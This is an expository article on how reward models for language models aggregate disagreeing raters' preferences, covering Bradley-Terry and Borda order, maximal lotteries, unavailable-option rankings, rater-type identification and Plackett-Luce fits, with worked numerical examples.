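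The number of possible effects grows quickly with the number of options. Among 16 replies there are 240 effects of one reply on another, and more than 500,000 effects if we include every combination. *DeepHalo* uses a neural network to calculate the effects from the options' features, so what it learns from one menu can apply to similar options in another. Each layer combines the options into a summary of the menu and uses it to adjust each option's representation. The first layer captures the effects of single options, and each further layer adds combinations with one more option. Zhang and colleagues can therefore limit the size of the combinations by choosing the number of layers.

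A reward model built this way would have to rescore the remaining replies whenever one disappeared, and their order could change. That would help with decoys that are still on the menu, but not with phantoms. Once an option leaves the menu, the formula no longer includes its effects, so the model makes the same prediction whether a user has just lost that option or never saw it. For the beers, it would predict the same share for the target in both cases, although the observed shares were 64% and 42%.

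A developer could represent that difference by keeping the missing reply as an input, preventing the model from choosing it, and recording whether the user had seen it and why it was withdrawn. The training data would then need to include choices people made after a reply was withdrawn, with examples of different reasons for the withdrawal.

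## Pooling many raters into one score

A reward model can rank the wrong reply second even if no rater's choices depend on which other replies are available. This can happen simply because raters disagree and a single list of scores has to represent them all.

### Why the fit follows average win rates

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's verdict but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to such data rank replies by average win rate, as in the earlier voting example with a near-copy. This is the Borda order, the same ranking that a Borda count of votes would give.

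The proof starts from the loss. Let P(i > j) be the share of raters who prefer reply i to reply j. The loss is lowest where a small change in any score makes no difference to it, and for each reply i this gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i > j)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for reply i if it is compared once with every other reply, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. The fit therefore reproduces each reply's total wins, though not necessarily its result against any particular reply. If the model scores B above C, it gives B a better chance than C of beating any third reply, and a better than even chance of beating C, so B's predicted total is higher. Since the totals match, B's actual total is higher too.

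Besides the unlimited comparisons and freely varying scores mentioned earlier, this argument holds only if raters see every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

They tested the result on options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Options at 0.8 or above were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but it wins only half its comparisons, the same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The fitted scores followed the win rates closely and differed from the average values.

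### A hundred raters and three replies

Suppose 100 raters rank three replies as follows:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 35 | A | C | B |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 20 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, so it is the obvious reply to use. C beats B by 55 to 45. The average win rates are 67.5% for A, 45% for B and 37.5% for C. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons puts B 0.63 below A and C 0.84 below A, so if a filter blocks A, the system uses B rather than C.

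But 55 of the 100 raters prefer C to B, including 35 of the 55 whose first choice was A. In the dinner example, the score list suited the group as a whole but not the people who had wanted beef stew. Here it suits neither the whole group nor the raters who wanted A. If the developer deletes A from the data and refits, C scores 0.20 above B, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

B's lead comes entirely from comparisons with A, the reply that is no longer available. B gets 25 more votes than C against A, but 10 fewer than C when the two are compared directly.

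This dependence on A also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for Borda counting in general. The 20 raters who rank C first rank A last. If 16 of them claimed to prefer A to B, B's total would fall from 90 votes to 74, just below C's 75. C would then take second place even though no rater had changed their choice between B and C, which is the kind of effect that Arrow's condition rules out.

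### The case for B

One argument for ranking B above C is that B nearly beat A, the best reply, while C lost to A heavily. B's narrow loss may be a sign of strength that the direct comparison with C misses. Similarly, a chess player who takes 45% of the points from the champion usually deserves a higher rating than one who takes 20%, even if the first has a slightly losing record against the second.

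This reasoning is correct when raters differ only by noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average values if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. But in such a population, a majority also prefers the reply with the higher average value, so if B deserved second place on these grounds, most raters would prefer it to C. Most prefer C instead.

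The fitted model's predictions fail for the other pairs as well:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 65% |
| A over C | 80% | 70% |
| B over C | 45% | 55% |

A developer would need enough data to notice these errors. With 100 verdicts on each pair, all from different raters, a population that followed the Bradley-Terry formula would produce a misfit this large about once in 5,000 tries. With only 10 verdicts on each pair, it would do so about one time in four. The direct comparison of B with C would then be weak evidence by itself, so it would be reasonable to use the comparisons with A as well. Since most replies appear in a single comparison, the defence has some force in practice.

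Another version of the defence is that B's supporters may feel more strongly than C's. The 25 raters who put B first placed A between B and C, which might mean that they see a large difference between B and C. If each place in a ranking is worth one unit, B's supporters prefer B to C by a total of 70 units, and C's supporters prefer C to B by 55. But if the difference between B and C is worth one unit to everybody, wherever they rank A, C leads by 55 to 45. The rankings are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, so a developer who wants to defend B this way needs other evidence, such as ratings of how much better one reply is than another.

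Neither version helps the people who lost A. B leads because of 25 raters whose first choice was B, and they can still have it.

### When some pairs appear more often

If raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, showing them some pairs more often than others would change how precise the scores are but wouldn't bias them. When raters don't follow it, the order of the scores can depend on how often each pair is shown. In the 100-rater example, C moves ahead of B once raters see the pair B and C more than two and a half times as often as each of the other pairs.

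The opposite happens if the developer compares each reply only with the best one, A. B's score then depends on the 45% of raters who prefer it to A, and C's on the 20% who prefer it to A. The fitted model puts B 1.19 above C and predicts that 77% of raters prefer B to C, although only 45% do. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Procaccia and colleagues work out what happens when each pair's weight is the product of a weight for each of its two replies. This would happen if a developer drew the two replies independently and some replies came up more often than others. The scores then follow a weighted win rate,

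$$\sum_{y} w_y\, P(x > y)$$

where $w_y$ is the weight of opponent y and a reply counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. B stays second only as long as A makes up more than a sixth of the draws. Below that, good results against A no longer make up for losing to C.

The replies in a training set usually come from a language model, so these weights depend partly on which replies the model tends to produce. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's related objection to treating RLHF as an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the replies in RLHF are drawn from a vast space by a model that changes as the developer collects data. A later round of data collection could therefore change which reply comes second even if the raters' tastes stayed the same.

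### Pooling two sets of instructions

Raters can also disagree because they are following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They had an AI model relabel half the comparisons by the other criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

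The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the pooled model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary requests, so dropping the helpfulness data would not have solved the problem.

Their remedy is to learn a range of possible values for each reply instead of one score. A reply that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range. When they ranked replies by the low end of the range, the best version of this method put the harmful reply first in 13.4% of pairs, and it was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the pooled model. A fallback order built this way would avoid replies that a minority finds terrible. It would still not show what A's supporters want next, because the method treats the values of different replies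 as independent. The method can show that raters disagree about A and about C, but finding out whether the people who like A also like C requires a model with separate types of rater.

### Dropping a colour

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, simulated a case in which removing an option reverses a trained language model's answer. Two fifths of the simulated population ranked red first, green second and blue last. The other three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from this population, fitted a reward model, and trained a small open model from Google to name its favourite colour.

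Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, but red beats green unanimously, which gives red a higher average win rate than blue. The trained model answered "red" almost every time. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure without green, which was nobody's first choice, the new model answered "blue" almost every time.

This example deletes data from the training set and retrains the model. The effect would have been different if a filter had blocked red while the first model stayed in use. The win rates put blue second, so a best-of-n system would then have chosen blue, the majority's favourite. The error in this example is in first place in the ranking, while in the 100-rater example it is in second.

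Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the score list with a *maximal lottery*, a rule from voting theory that assigns each option a probability. It resembles a game in which two players each name a reply, and the player whose reply more raters prefer wins an amount equal to the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of mixing replies that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If M(x, y) is the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, the lottery π satisfies

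$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(x)\, M(x, y)\, \pi'(y) \geq 0$$

for every other lottery π′.

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a reply that beats each of the others. In the colour example that reply is blue, with or without green. The margin between two replies depends only on those two, so deleting a third doesn't change it. Deleting a reply that had no probability also leaves the lottery maximal, because the opponent just has fewer options. The researchers trained a second language model with a method that approximates a maximal lottery, and it answered "blue" in both versions.

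For the 100 raters, the lottery gives all the probability to A. Recalculating it without A gives all the probability to C. The recalculation is needed because the original lottery doesn't rank the options below A, and drawing from it again would produce A.

Redrawing can also go wrong when the lottery mixes several replies. Suppose one rater ranks three colours, from best to worst, as red, blue, green, a second ranks them green, red, blue, and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 2 to 1, and the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. If red becomes unavailable, redrawing gives blue and green an equal chance. But two of the three raters prefer blue to green, so a recalculated lottery would always choose blue.

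One drawback of the method is that it can give different answers to the same request at random when preferences form such a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this fairer than the ordinary procedure, which chose green every time in their simulation of a cycle, for no good reason. Users who get different answers to the same question may not find it fairer.

Another drawback of maximal lotteries is that a bare majority fully determines the outcome. Blue is the last choice of 40% of the population, while red is everyone's first or second choice. If the majority liked red almost as much as blue, red could be the better answer, but a maximal lottery would never choose it.

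The simulation also tested the lottery under easier conditions than real training would. The researchers calculated the percentages for each pair of colours directly from the comparisons, which is easy with three colours and more than 2,000 verdicts. Most pairs of real replies have no verdicts, so a developer would have to train another model to predict them, and that model's mistakes would affect the lottery's results.

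### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates change a Bradley-Terry fit because each copy counts as another opponent. In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues created duplicates by adding answers about restaurants to a dataset that already had answers about food. Romance lost the top place to art, and the simulated raters' tastes explain why:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
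|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

Raters prefer art to food by 70 to 30, and food to romance by 60 to 40. If they always followed these tastes, romance would have an average win rate of 55% against the other two topics and art would have 50%. Adding restaurants as a second food topic would lower romance to 50% and raise art to 57%. Extra answers about food therefore help art and hurt romance, without changing how anybody compares art with romance.

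Procaccia and colleagues prove that the usual fit has this weakness even with unlimited data, and propose a weighted version. It places all possible replies in a space, with similar replies close together, and gives each reply in the data a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data. It multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both replies. When someone adds a near-copy of a reply, the two split roughly the weight the original had, and the rest of the ranking hardly changes.

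In a two-dimensional example, three replies sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a copy is added slightly to its left, the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Together they weigh 0.42, so the other two replies lose only a little weight. On the Paris data, the weighted fit gave the three topics about the same average scores with and without the answers about restaurants.

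The method assumes that raters give similar values to replies with similar text. This could fail when two replies give opening times that differ by one digit, since one may be right and the other wrong. For the 100 raters, if A, B and C are equally far apart, all three get the same weight, so the weighted fit is the same as the ordinary one and B still comes second. The weights prevent extra copies of a reply from changing the order, but removing a reply that has no copy can still change it.

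### Choosing a ranking for missing options

A developer who expects some replies to become unavailable could look for the ranking that works best when they do. In *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, Lu and Boutilier (2010) study this problem for groups such as hiring committees, which vote on applicants before knowing who will accept an offer. The committee makes offers in ranked order until someone accepts, so the ranking determines its choice from whichever applicants remain.

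In their model, each of m options is missing with the same probability p, independently of the others. A voter is disappointed if the list selects anything other than her own favourite among the options that remain. The best ranking r minimises the expected number of disappointed voters:

$$D_p(r) = \sum_{v}\sum_{S} p^{\,m-|S|}(1-p)^{|S|}\; \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}(r, S) \neq \mathrm{top}(v, S)\big]$$

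The sums run over every voter v and every possible menu S. The powers of p and 1 − p give the probability of S, and the last factor is 1 if v is disappointed and 0 otherwise.

Lu and Boutilier prove that an option with at least half of the first choices can always go at the top of a best ranking. After that option is removed from every vote, the same rule applies to the remaining options. Among the 100 raters, A has 55 first choices and goes first. With A removed, C has 55 and goes second. The best ranking is therefore A, C, B for any p between 0 and 1.

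If each reply is missing 10% of the time, the best ranking disappoints 41.7 raters on average and the Borda order disappoints 42.5. These averages understate how much the choice of ranking can matter, because the two rankings give different results only when A is missing and B and C are both available. In that case, the Borda order falls back to B, which disappoints 55 raters, and the best ranking falls back to C, which disappoints 45.

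The best ranking depends on how often options go missing. If they never do, only the top place matters, and it goes to the option with the most first choices. When p is very close to 1 and nearly every option is usually missing, the best ranking is always a *Kemeny ranking*, one that disagrees with as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. The ranking matters only when at least two options are left, and exactly two is by far the most likely such case, so the order within each pair matters most.

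When p is small, a Kemeny ranking can disappoint almost twice as many people as necessary. Suppose 49 voters rank four options a, b, c, d, another 25 rank them c, b, a, d, and the last 25 rank them d, b, a, c. A majority prefers b to each of the other options, so the Kemeny ranking puts b first. But b is everyone's second choice, so when all four options are available, choosing b disappoints all 99 voters, while choosing option a disappoints only 50. This result depends on treating a second choice as no better than a last one. Lu and Boutilier chose that measure for simplicity and note that their model could use others.

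The Borda order is connected to a shortcut they propose for finding a good ranking quickly. It scores each option once, by the number of voters who would probably have something they liked better available. An option in place k on a voter's list adds

$$1 - p^{\,k-1}$$

to its score, and the options with the lowest totals go first. As p approaches 1, this expression becomes proportional to k − 1. Every place then costs the same, and the result is the Borda order.

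A slower method fills one place at a time, recalculating the scores after each place is filled and giving the next place to any option with at least half of the remaining first choices. For the 100 raters, the quick method ranks the options A, B, C for every value of p, while the slower one ranks them A, C, B. This is much like the difference between reading second place off the old scores and refitting without A.

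The shortcut did surprisingly well on average in Lu and Boutilier's simulations. With 8 options, 40 voters and p at 0.3, it disappointed 0.4% more voters than the best ranking, compared with 0.05% for the slower method and 1.6% for a Kemeny ranking. With p at 0.95, where the shortcut is close to Borda, the figures were 0.8% for the shortcut, 0.7% for the slower method and 0.03% for Kemeny. This suggests that the Borda order is often a decent guide. But the simulated voters came from a handful of types, each of which ranked options by repeatedly applying Luce's rule, and real raters may be harder to summarise.

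Sometimes no fixed ranking can satisfy the majority after every removal, as in the colour example with a cycle. The list red, blue, green gives red when blue is missing, although two of the three raters prefer green. Lu and Boutilier show that, without the restriction to a list, the best policy is to recount the first choices for each menu. They prefer lists because people can easily understand and follow them, but this matters less when a computer that already has the votes makes the choice.

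The assumption that options go missing independently also fits hiring better than it fits filters. One applicant turning down a job doesn't make similar applicants more likely to refuse, but a fact-check that blocks one reply about a library's opening hours will probably block its paraphrase too.

### Winners that survive deletions

In *Robust Winners and Winner Determination Policies under Candidate Uncertainty*, Boutilier, Lang and colleagues later asked when a group can name a winner without knowing which options are available. They call an option a robust winner if it is available and would win no matter which of the uncertain options are missing.

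Many winners fail this test. In one of their examples, four voters rank three options a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Option a has the most first choices. If b is missing, however, b's three supporters move to c, which then beats a by 5 to 4. A group that knows a is available must therefore also find out about b or c before it can be sure that a should win.

Boutilier and colleagues look for the order of checking options' availability that finds the winner with the fewest checks on average. In an example with five options, each available 90% of the time, their order takes an average of 2.1 checks. A travel assistant could use the same idea if every check meant a slow query to an airline. Finding the best order takes a lot of computing, because the work roughly triples with each additional uncertain option.

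How hard it is to recognise a robust winner depends on the voting rule. If the rule picks the option with the most first choices, nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The problem is easy for some rules that use only the majorities between pairs, because removing a third option can't change those majorities.

Among the colours, red has the highest average win rate but isn't robust, because blue leads once green is removed. Among the 100 raters, A is robust, but that doesn't make B a good fallback. A developer can check the second place by applying the same test to the replies that remain without A. A reply that beats each of the others directly stays the majority's choice whichever of them drop out later. C passes this test, but B doesn't. With 16 replies, checking one candidate for second place means comparing it directly with the 14 others below the top, rather than comparing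 all 105 pairs among the remaining 15.

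## What pairwise comparisons, top-1 choices and full rankings each recover

Direct comparisons can show which remaining reply beats the others once the best one is removed, but not always what the people who preferred it would choose instead. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs also split 50–50 if half the raters rank the replies A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. When A is removed, its supporters all move to B in the first population and to C in the second. A developer who knows only how each pair splits can't predict which reply A's supporters will choose.

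### What each kind of data leaves out

A top-1 choice, in which the rater names only the best option in a menu, has a different gap. This table compares the two populations with a third:

| Rankings, half the raters each | Pairwise results | First choices from all three | A's supporters fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | every pair 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% | B |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | every pair 50–50 | A 50%, B 50% | C |
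| A, C, B and C, B, A | C beats B 100–0, other pairs 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% | C |

The first two populations have the same pairwise results, and the first and third have the same first choices. In each pair, the fallbacks that A's supporters want differ between the two populations.

With three replies, and raters whose rankings stay fixed, the two kinds of data together are enough. Anyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or ranks the replies A, B, C. If P(B, M) is the share of raters who choose B from menu M, the share who rank the replies A, B, C is therefore

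$$P(B, \{B, C\}) - P(B, \{A, B, C\})$$

In the earlier example with 100 raters, 45 preferred B to C, and 25 of those put B first. So 20 of A's 55 supporters fall back on B, and the other 35 fall back on C.

*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) gives an example of why one menu is not enough. A rater who ranks three replies A, B, C and one who ranks them A, C, B choose differently from only one menu, the pair B and C. But raters who rank A last also split on that pair, so choices from it alone don't distinguish A's supporters from A's opponents.

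The same subtraction can show where A's supporters would go in a larger menu. With 16 replies, a developer needs first choices from all 16 and from the 15 without A. Pairwise comparisons can't replace the choices from the 15.

With four replies, even the shares of first choices from every possible menu may not show where one reply's supporters would go if several replies disappeared. Suppose half the raters rank the replies A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Swapping the last two places in both rankings changes no shares, because it only affects the menu containing just C and D, and raters still split evenly between them. But if A and B both disappear, A's supporters all take C before the swap and D after it. A full ranking from each rater would reveal the difference, and so would each rater's answers to all six pairs, as long as the developer records who gave which answer.

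### Learning types of rater

Training data for reward models usually don't allow this kind of reconstruction, because each rater judges few replies to any one prompt and developers often ignore who judged what. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of the first example for data in which each rater makes a single comparison. In their model, each reply has measurable features, such as relevance or style, and a rater's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, then for any two replies whose scores differ by d in the first group,

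$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every pair splits 50–50 whatever the weights are, so even an unlimited number of raters can't reveal them. Raters with no preferences would produce the same data.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* suggests that a single model's poor predictions of new votes may mean that there are several types of rater. But indifferent raters would be equally hard to predict. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters and when it comes from forcing people to choose between replies they consider equal.

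Chidambaram and colleagues show that it is enough for each rater either to name the best of three replies or to compare many varied pairs. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi overstate this requirement, summarising the result as a need for rankings of three or more replies.

First choices among three replies can reveal differences between populations that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a short, a medium and a long reply differ only in length. Half the raters add 2 to a reply's score for each step up in length, the other half subtract 2, and both groups follow Luce's rule. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. But the medium reply gets only 12% of first choices, because most raters choose one of the extremes, whereas it would get 33% if nobody cared. If the long reply were removed, 87% of the raters who had chosen it would move to the medium one, compared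 with 50% if nobody cared about length.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier point that first choices from one menu can't show second choices, because it uses how first choices change as the replies change. The theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires menus whose replies vary freely in every feature and are unrelated to the rater's tastes. It also relies on the weighted-sum formula to apply what the developer learns from one menu to another. Whether anything similar holds for more general reward models is an open question.

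The alternative, many pairs per rater, becomes expensive quickly. A model with 1,000 features needs at least 1,000 suitably varied comparisons from each person.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a training method, EM-DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Expectation–maximisation (EM) is a standard way to sort data into groups that nobody has labelled. The developer chooses a number of types and starts with one copy of the language model for each. The first step estimates the chance that rater i belongs to type k from all the choices she has made:

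$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type k's share of the raters, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that copy k gives to the rater's j-th choice. The second step updates the shares and retrains each copy, weighting every rater's choices by the probability that she belongs to that copy's type. The two steps then repeat.

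The researchers tested the method on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who made one choice each. When raters chose from pairs, the best copy for each of the opposed personalities predicted preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time. With menus of three, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on more data with the personalities already labelled reached 76% and 77% for the opposed personalities, so using menus of three narrowed the gap but left most of it.

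In another test, each simulated rater answered 32 different questions, based on opinion polls from four countries. EM-DPO, using only pairs, was more accurate than a single DPO model for two countries and less accurate for the other two. Neither test removed a reply. Still, a system needs $\gamma_{ik}$ to choose a fallback for a particular user, because it gives the probability, based on her earlier choices, that she belongs to each type.

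### Picking the best or ruling out the worst

Pairwise data can also be ambiguous when all raters share the same underlying values. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, studied models in which the chooser adds an independent random error to each option's fixed value and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, choices from every menu follow Luce's rule. Yellott showed that other distributions give exactly the same pairwise probabilities, but only the double exponential still matches Luce's rule when the experiment also includes menus of three.

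Flipping the double exponential distribution left to right gives one of the alternatives. It describes raters who repeatedly rule out the worst reply, with probabilities proportional to one over each reply's weight, until one is left. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. Whether raters pick the best or rule out the worst, A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and A beats C four-fifths of the time. With all three replies on the menu, the results differ:

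| | Raters pick the best | Raters rule out the worst |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of first choices | 57% | 61% |
| B's share of first choices | 29% | 29% |
| C's share of first choices | 14% | 10% |
| A's supporters who would take B next | 67% | 63% |

B is the more common fallback either way, so this ambiguity is less serious than the one about rater types, which can reverse the order. Models that aren't exactly equivalent on pairs can still be hard to tell apart. For example, Luce published a table showing that normally distributed errors give almost the same pairwise predictions as his own rule.

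### One population and three fits

The earlier example shows how much the choice of data can matter. In it, 60% of raters prefer both short replies, 1 and 2, to the long reply 3, and the rest prefer reply 3. Suppose each group is also evenly divided over which short reply is better. If a filter blocks reply 1, 60% of raters prefer reply 2 to reply 3. Fitting one list of scores to unlimited pairwise comparisons, top-1 choices or full rankings gives three different predictions of that figure.

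With top-1 choices, vote-splitting reverses the order, as before. Luce's rule gives the replies weights of 3, 3 and 4, so if one of the weight-3 replies is removed, the other's predicted share is 3/7, or 43%.

In pairwise comparisons, each short reply beats reply 3 by 60 to 40, and the two short replies tie. A weight of 3 for each short reply and 2 for reply 3 fits all three results exactly, so the predicted share for a short reply against reply 3 is 60%. Splitting full rankings into pairs gives the same counts and therefore the same prediction.

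The third fit uses the full rankings directly, with the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as repeated use of Luce's rule, in which the rater picks the best reply, removes it, and picks again with the same weights. The probability that she ranks n replies in the order $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

$$\prod_{m=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r(y_m)}}{\sum_{k=m}^{n} e^{r(y_k)}}$$

Economists usually call the Plackett-Luce model the rank-ordered logit or the exploded logit, and the manual page for Stata's *cmrologit* lists both names.

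The two short replies must get the same weight, since the raters treat them alike. Call it w, and give reply 3 a weight of 1. A ranking with both short replies ahead of reply 3 then has probability

$$\frac{w}{2w+1} \cdot \frac{w}{w+1}$$

and a ranking with reply 3 first has probability

$$\frac{1}{2w+1} \cdot \frac{1}{2}$$

The first kind makes up 60% of the data and the second kind 40%, so the average log-probability, apart from a constant, is

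$$1.2 \ln w - \ln(2w+1) - 0.6 \ln(w+1)$$

It is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{1.2}{w} - \frac{2}{2w+1} - \frac{0.6}{w+1} = 0$$

Multiplying out gives $0.8w^2 - w - 1.2 = 0$, and the positive solution is w = 2. The model therefore predicts that 2/3 of raters prefer reply 2 to reply 3.

| Data and model | Weights of replies 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted share preferring reply 2 to reply 3 |
|---|---|---|
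| Top-1 choices, Luce's rule | 3, 3, 4 | 43% |
| Pairs, or rankings split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | 3, 3, 2 | 60% |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | 2, 2, 1 | 67% |

The Plackett-Luce fit is a compromise, because no single set of weights can reproduce both the first and second picks. The first picks alone would give w = 0.75, as in the top-1 fit. The second picks alone would push w towards infinity, because everyone who picks a short reply first picks the other short one next. With w = 2, the model gives reply 3 only 20% of first choices, half the true figure.

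Pairwise comparisons give the best result here, but that depends on the population. In the example with 100 raters, 55 prefer C to B, yet all three fits put B second and predict that about 55% of raters prefer B to C. The full rankings contain the right answer, since a developer can delete A from every ranking and count again, but fitting one fixed list of scores discards that information.

### A test on reward models

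Xu and colleagues tested for the top-1 failure in a trained reward model. They collected replies to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4, which gave more detail. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one reply from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

GPT-4 also simulated the raters. Its instructions described someone who wanted to learn more about the question in 70% of cases, and someone who wanted a concise answer in the other 30%. These raters picked a GPT-4 reply about 70% of the time with either format. The researchers used Luce's rule to train reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested them on 1,000 pairs.

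The model trained on pairs predicted the preferred reply about 70% of the time. The model trained on menus of four did so less than 50% of the time, and it tended to give GPT-3.5's replies the higher score.

The reversal happens because the three GPT-4 replies split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 reply gets 30%. Luce's rule therefore scores the GPT-3.5 reply higher than each GPT-4 reply and predicts that it wins a direct comparison with any one of them 56% of the time.

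Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result for raters who care only about which of two kinds a reply belongs to. Scores fitted to menus of three or more replies favour the less popular kind when the share of raters who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the replies in menus containing both. In the experiment, GPT-4's replies received 70% of the choices but made up 75% of the replies in the menus. If 80% of the raters had preferred them, the scores would have ranked the two kinds correctly. A language model that usually writes the popular kind of reply makes the failure more likely, because it increases that kind's share of the menus.

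Two replies of each kind would have avoided the problem. Each GPT-4 reply would have got 35% of the choices and each GPT-3.5 reply 15%, the same ratio as in the pairs. Yellott describes a similar case in which a menu of coffee, tea and milk is expanded to offer the same number of identical cups of each. Coffee's total share should stay the same, and he proves that, among the models he studied, only Luce's rule guarantees this. The rule goes wrong when some options have more duplicates than others.

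The experiment used simulated raters and models that are now old, and the researchers report results for only one prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results. Newer models wouldn't change the arithmetic, which applies whenever raters divide their choices among similar replies. This might happen when a customer-service tool suggests several messages and the employee sends one.

### Turning larger menus into pairs

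Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into several pairs might give more robust results. Whether it does depends on which pairs the developer keeps. Suppose 100 raters each see one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies, and 70 of them prefer any GPT-4 reply to the GPT-3.5 one, while 30 have the opposite preference. Counting only pairs with one reply from each model, the results are:

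| Pairs the developer keeps | Wins for GPT-4 | Wins for GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen reply against each of the others | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| The chosen reply against one other at random | 23 | 30 | 44% |
| The best reply against the worst | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Every pair in a full ranking | 210 | 90 | 70% |

The first two methods repeat the original mistake, even though their data look like ordinary comparisons. When a GPT-3.5 reply wins, all its rivals come from GPT-4, but when a GPT-4 reply wins, only one of its three rivals comes from GPT-3.5, so the win often isn't recorded as a win over GPT-3.5. The common practice of pairing a judge's favourite with another reply chosen at random has this problem.

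Pairing each rater's first choice with their last works here, but it can misrepresent what the majority prefers. In the example with 100 raters, 25 put B first and C last, and nobody puts C first and B last. The data would show B beating C 25 to 0, although 55 of the 100 prefer C to B.

Keeping every pair from a full ranking avoids both problems. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Raters ranked 4 to 9 replies to each prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into every possible pair, from 6 pairs for 4 replies to 36 for 9. These pairs include direct comparisons between the second-best and third-best replies. Every pair from a ranking also appears equally often, so the fitted scores follow the Borda order.

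The 36 pairs come from one ranking, so they are not independent. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could contain. The InstructGPT developers found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

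In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao compared fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly to rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs. They proved that both methods converge on the right scores if raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and the true scores are a weighted sum of known features. The direct fit makes better use of the data, but that advantage depends on raters following the model. The raters in the three-reply example don't, and there the split pairs gave the correct 60% while the direct fit gave 67%, however much data the developer collected.

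### Noise in the lower ranks

Full rankings take more effort than single choices, and economists have long suspected that people rank the options near the bottom carelessly. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this concern to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin. Several studies have since found that the estimated effects of an option's features change as the analyst includes more of each ranking. In 1987, Hausman and Ruud observed that the estimates often shrink with each additional rank included, as if people chose more randomly among the options they liked less.

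If carelessness is the cause, a model can allow for it by giving each place in the ranking its own level of noise. Carelessly chosen last places would then have less effect on the estimated gaps at the top. Alternatively, the developer can discard the lower places. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, any number of top places gives the right scores with enough data.

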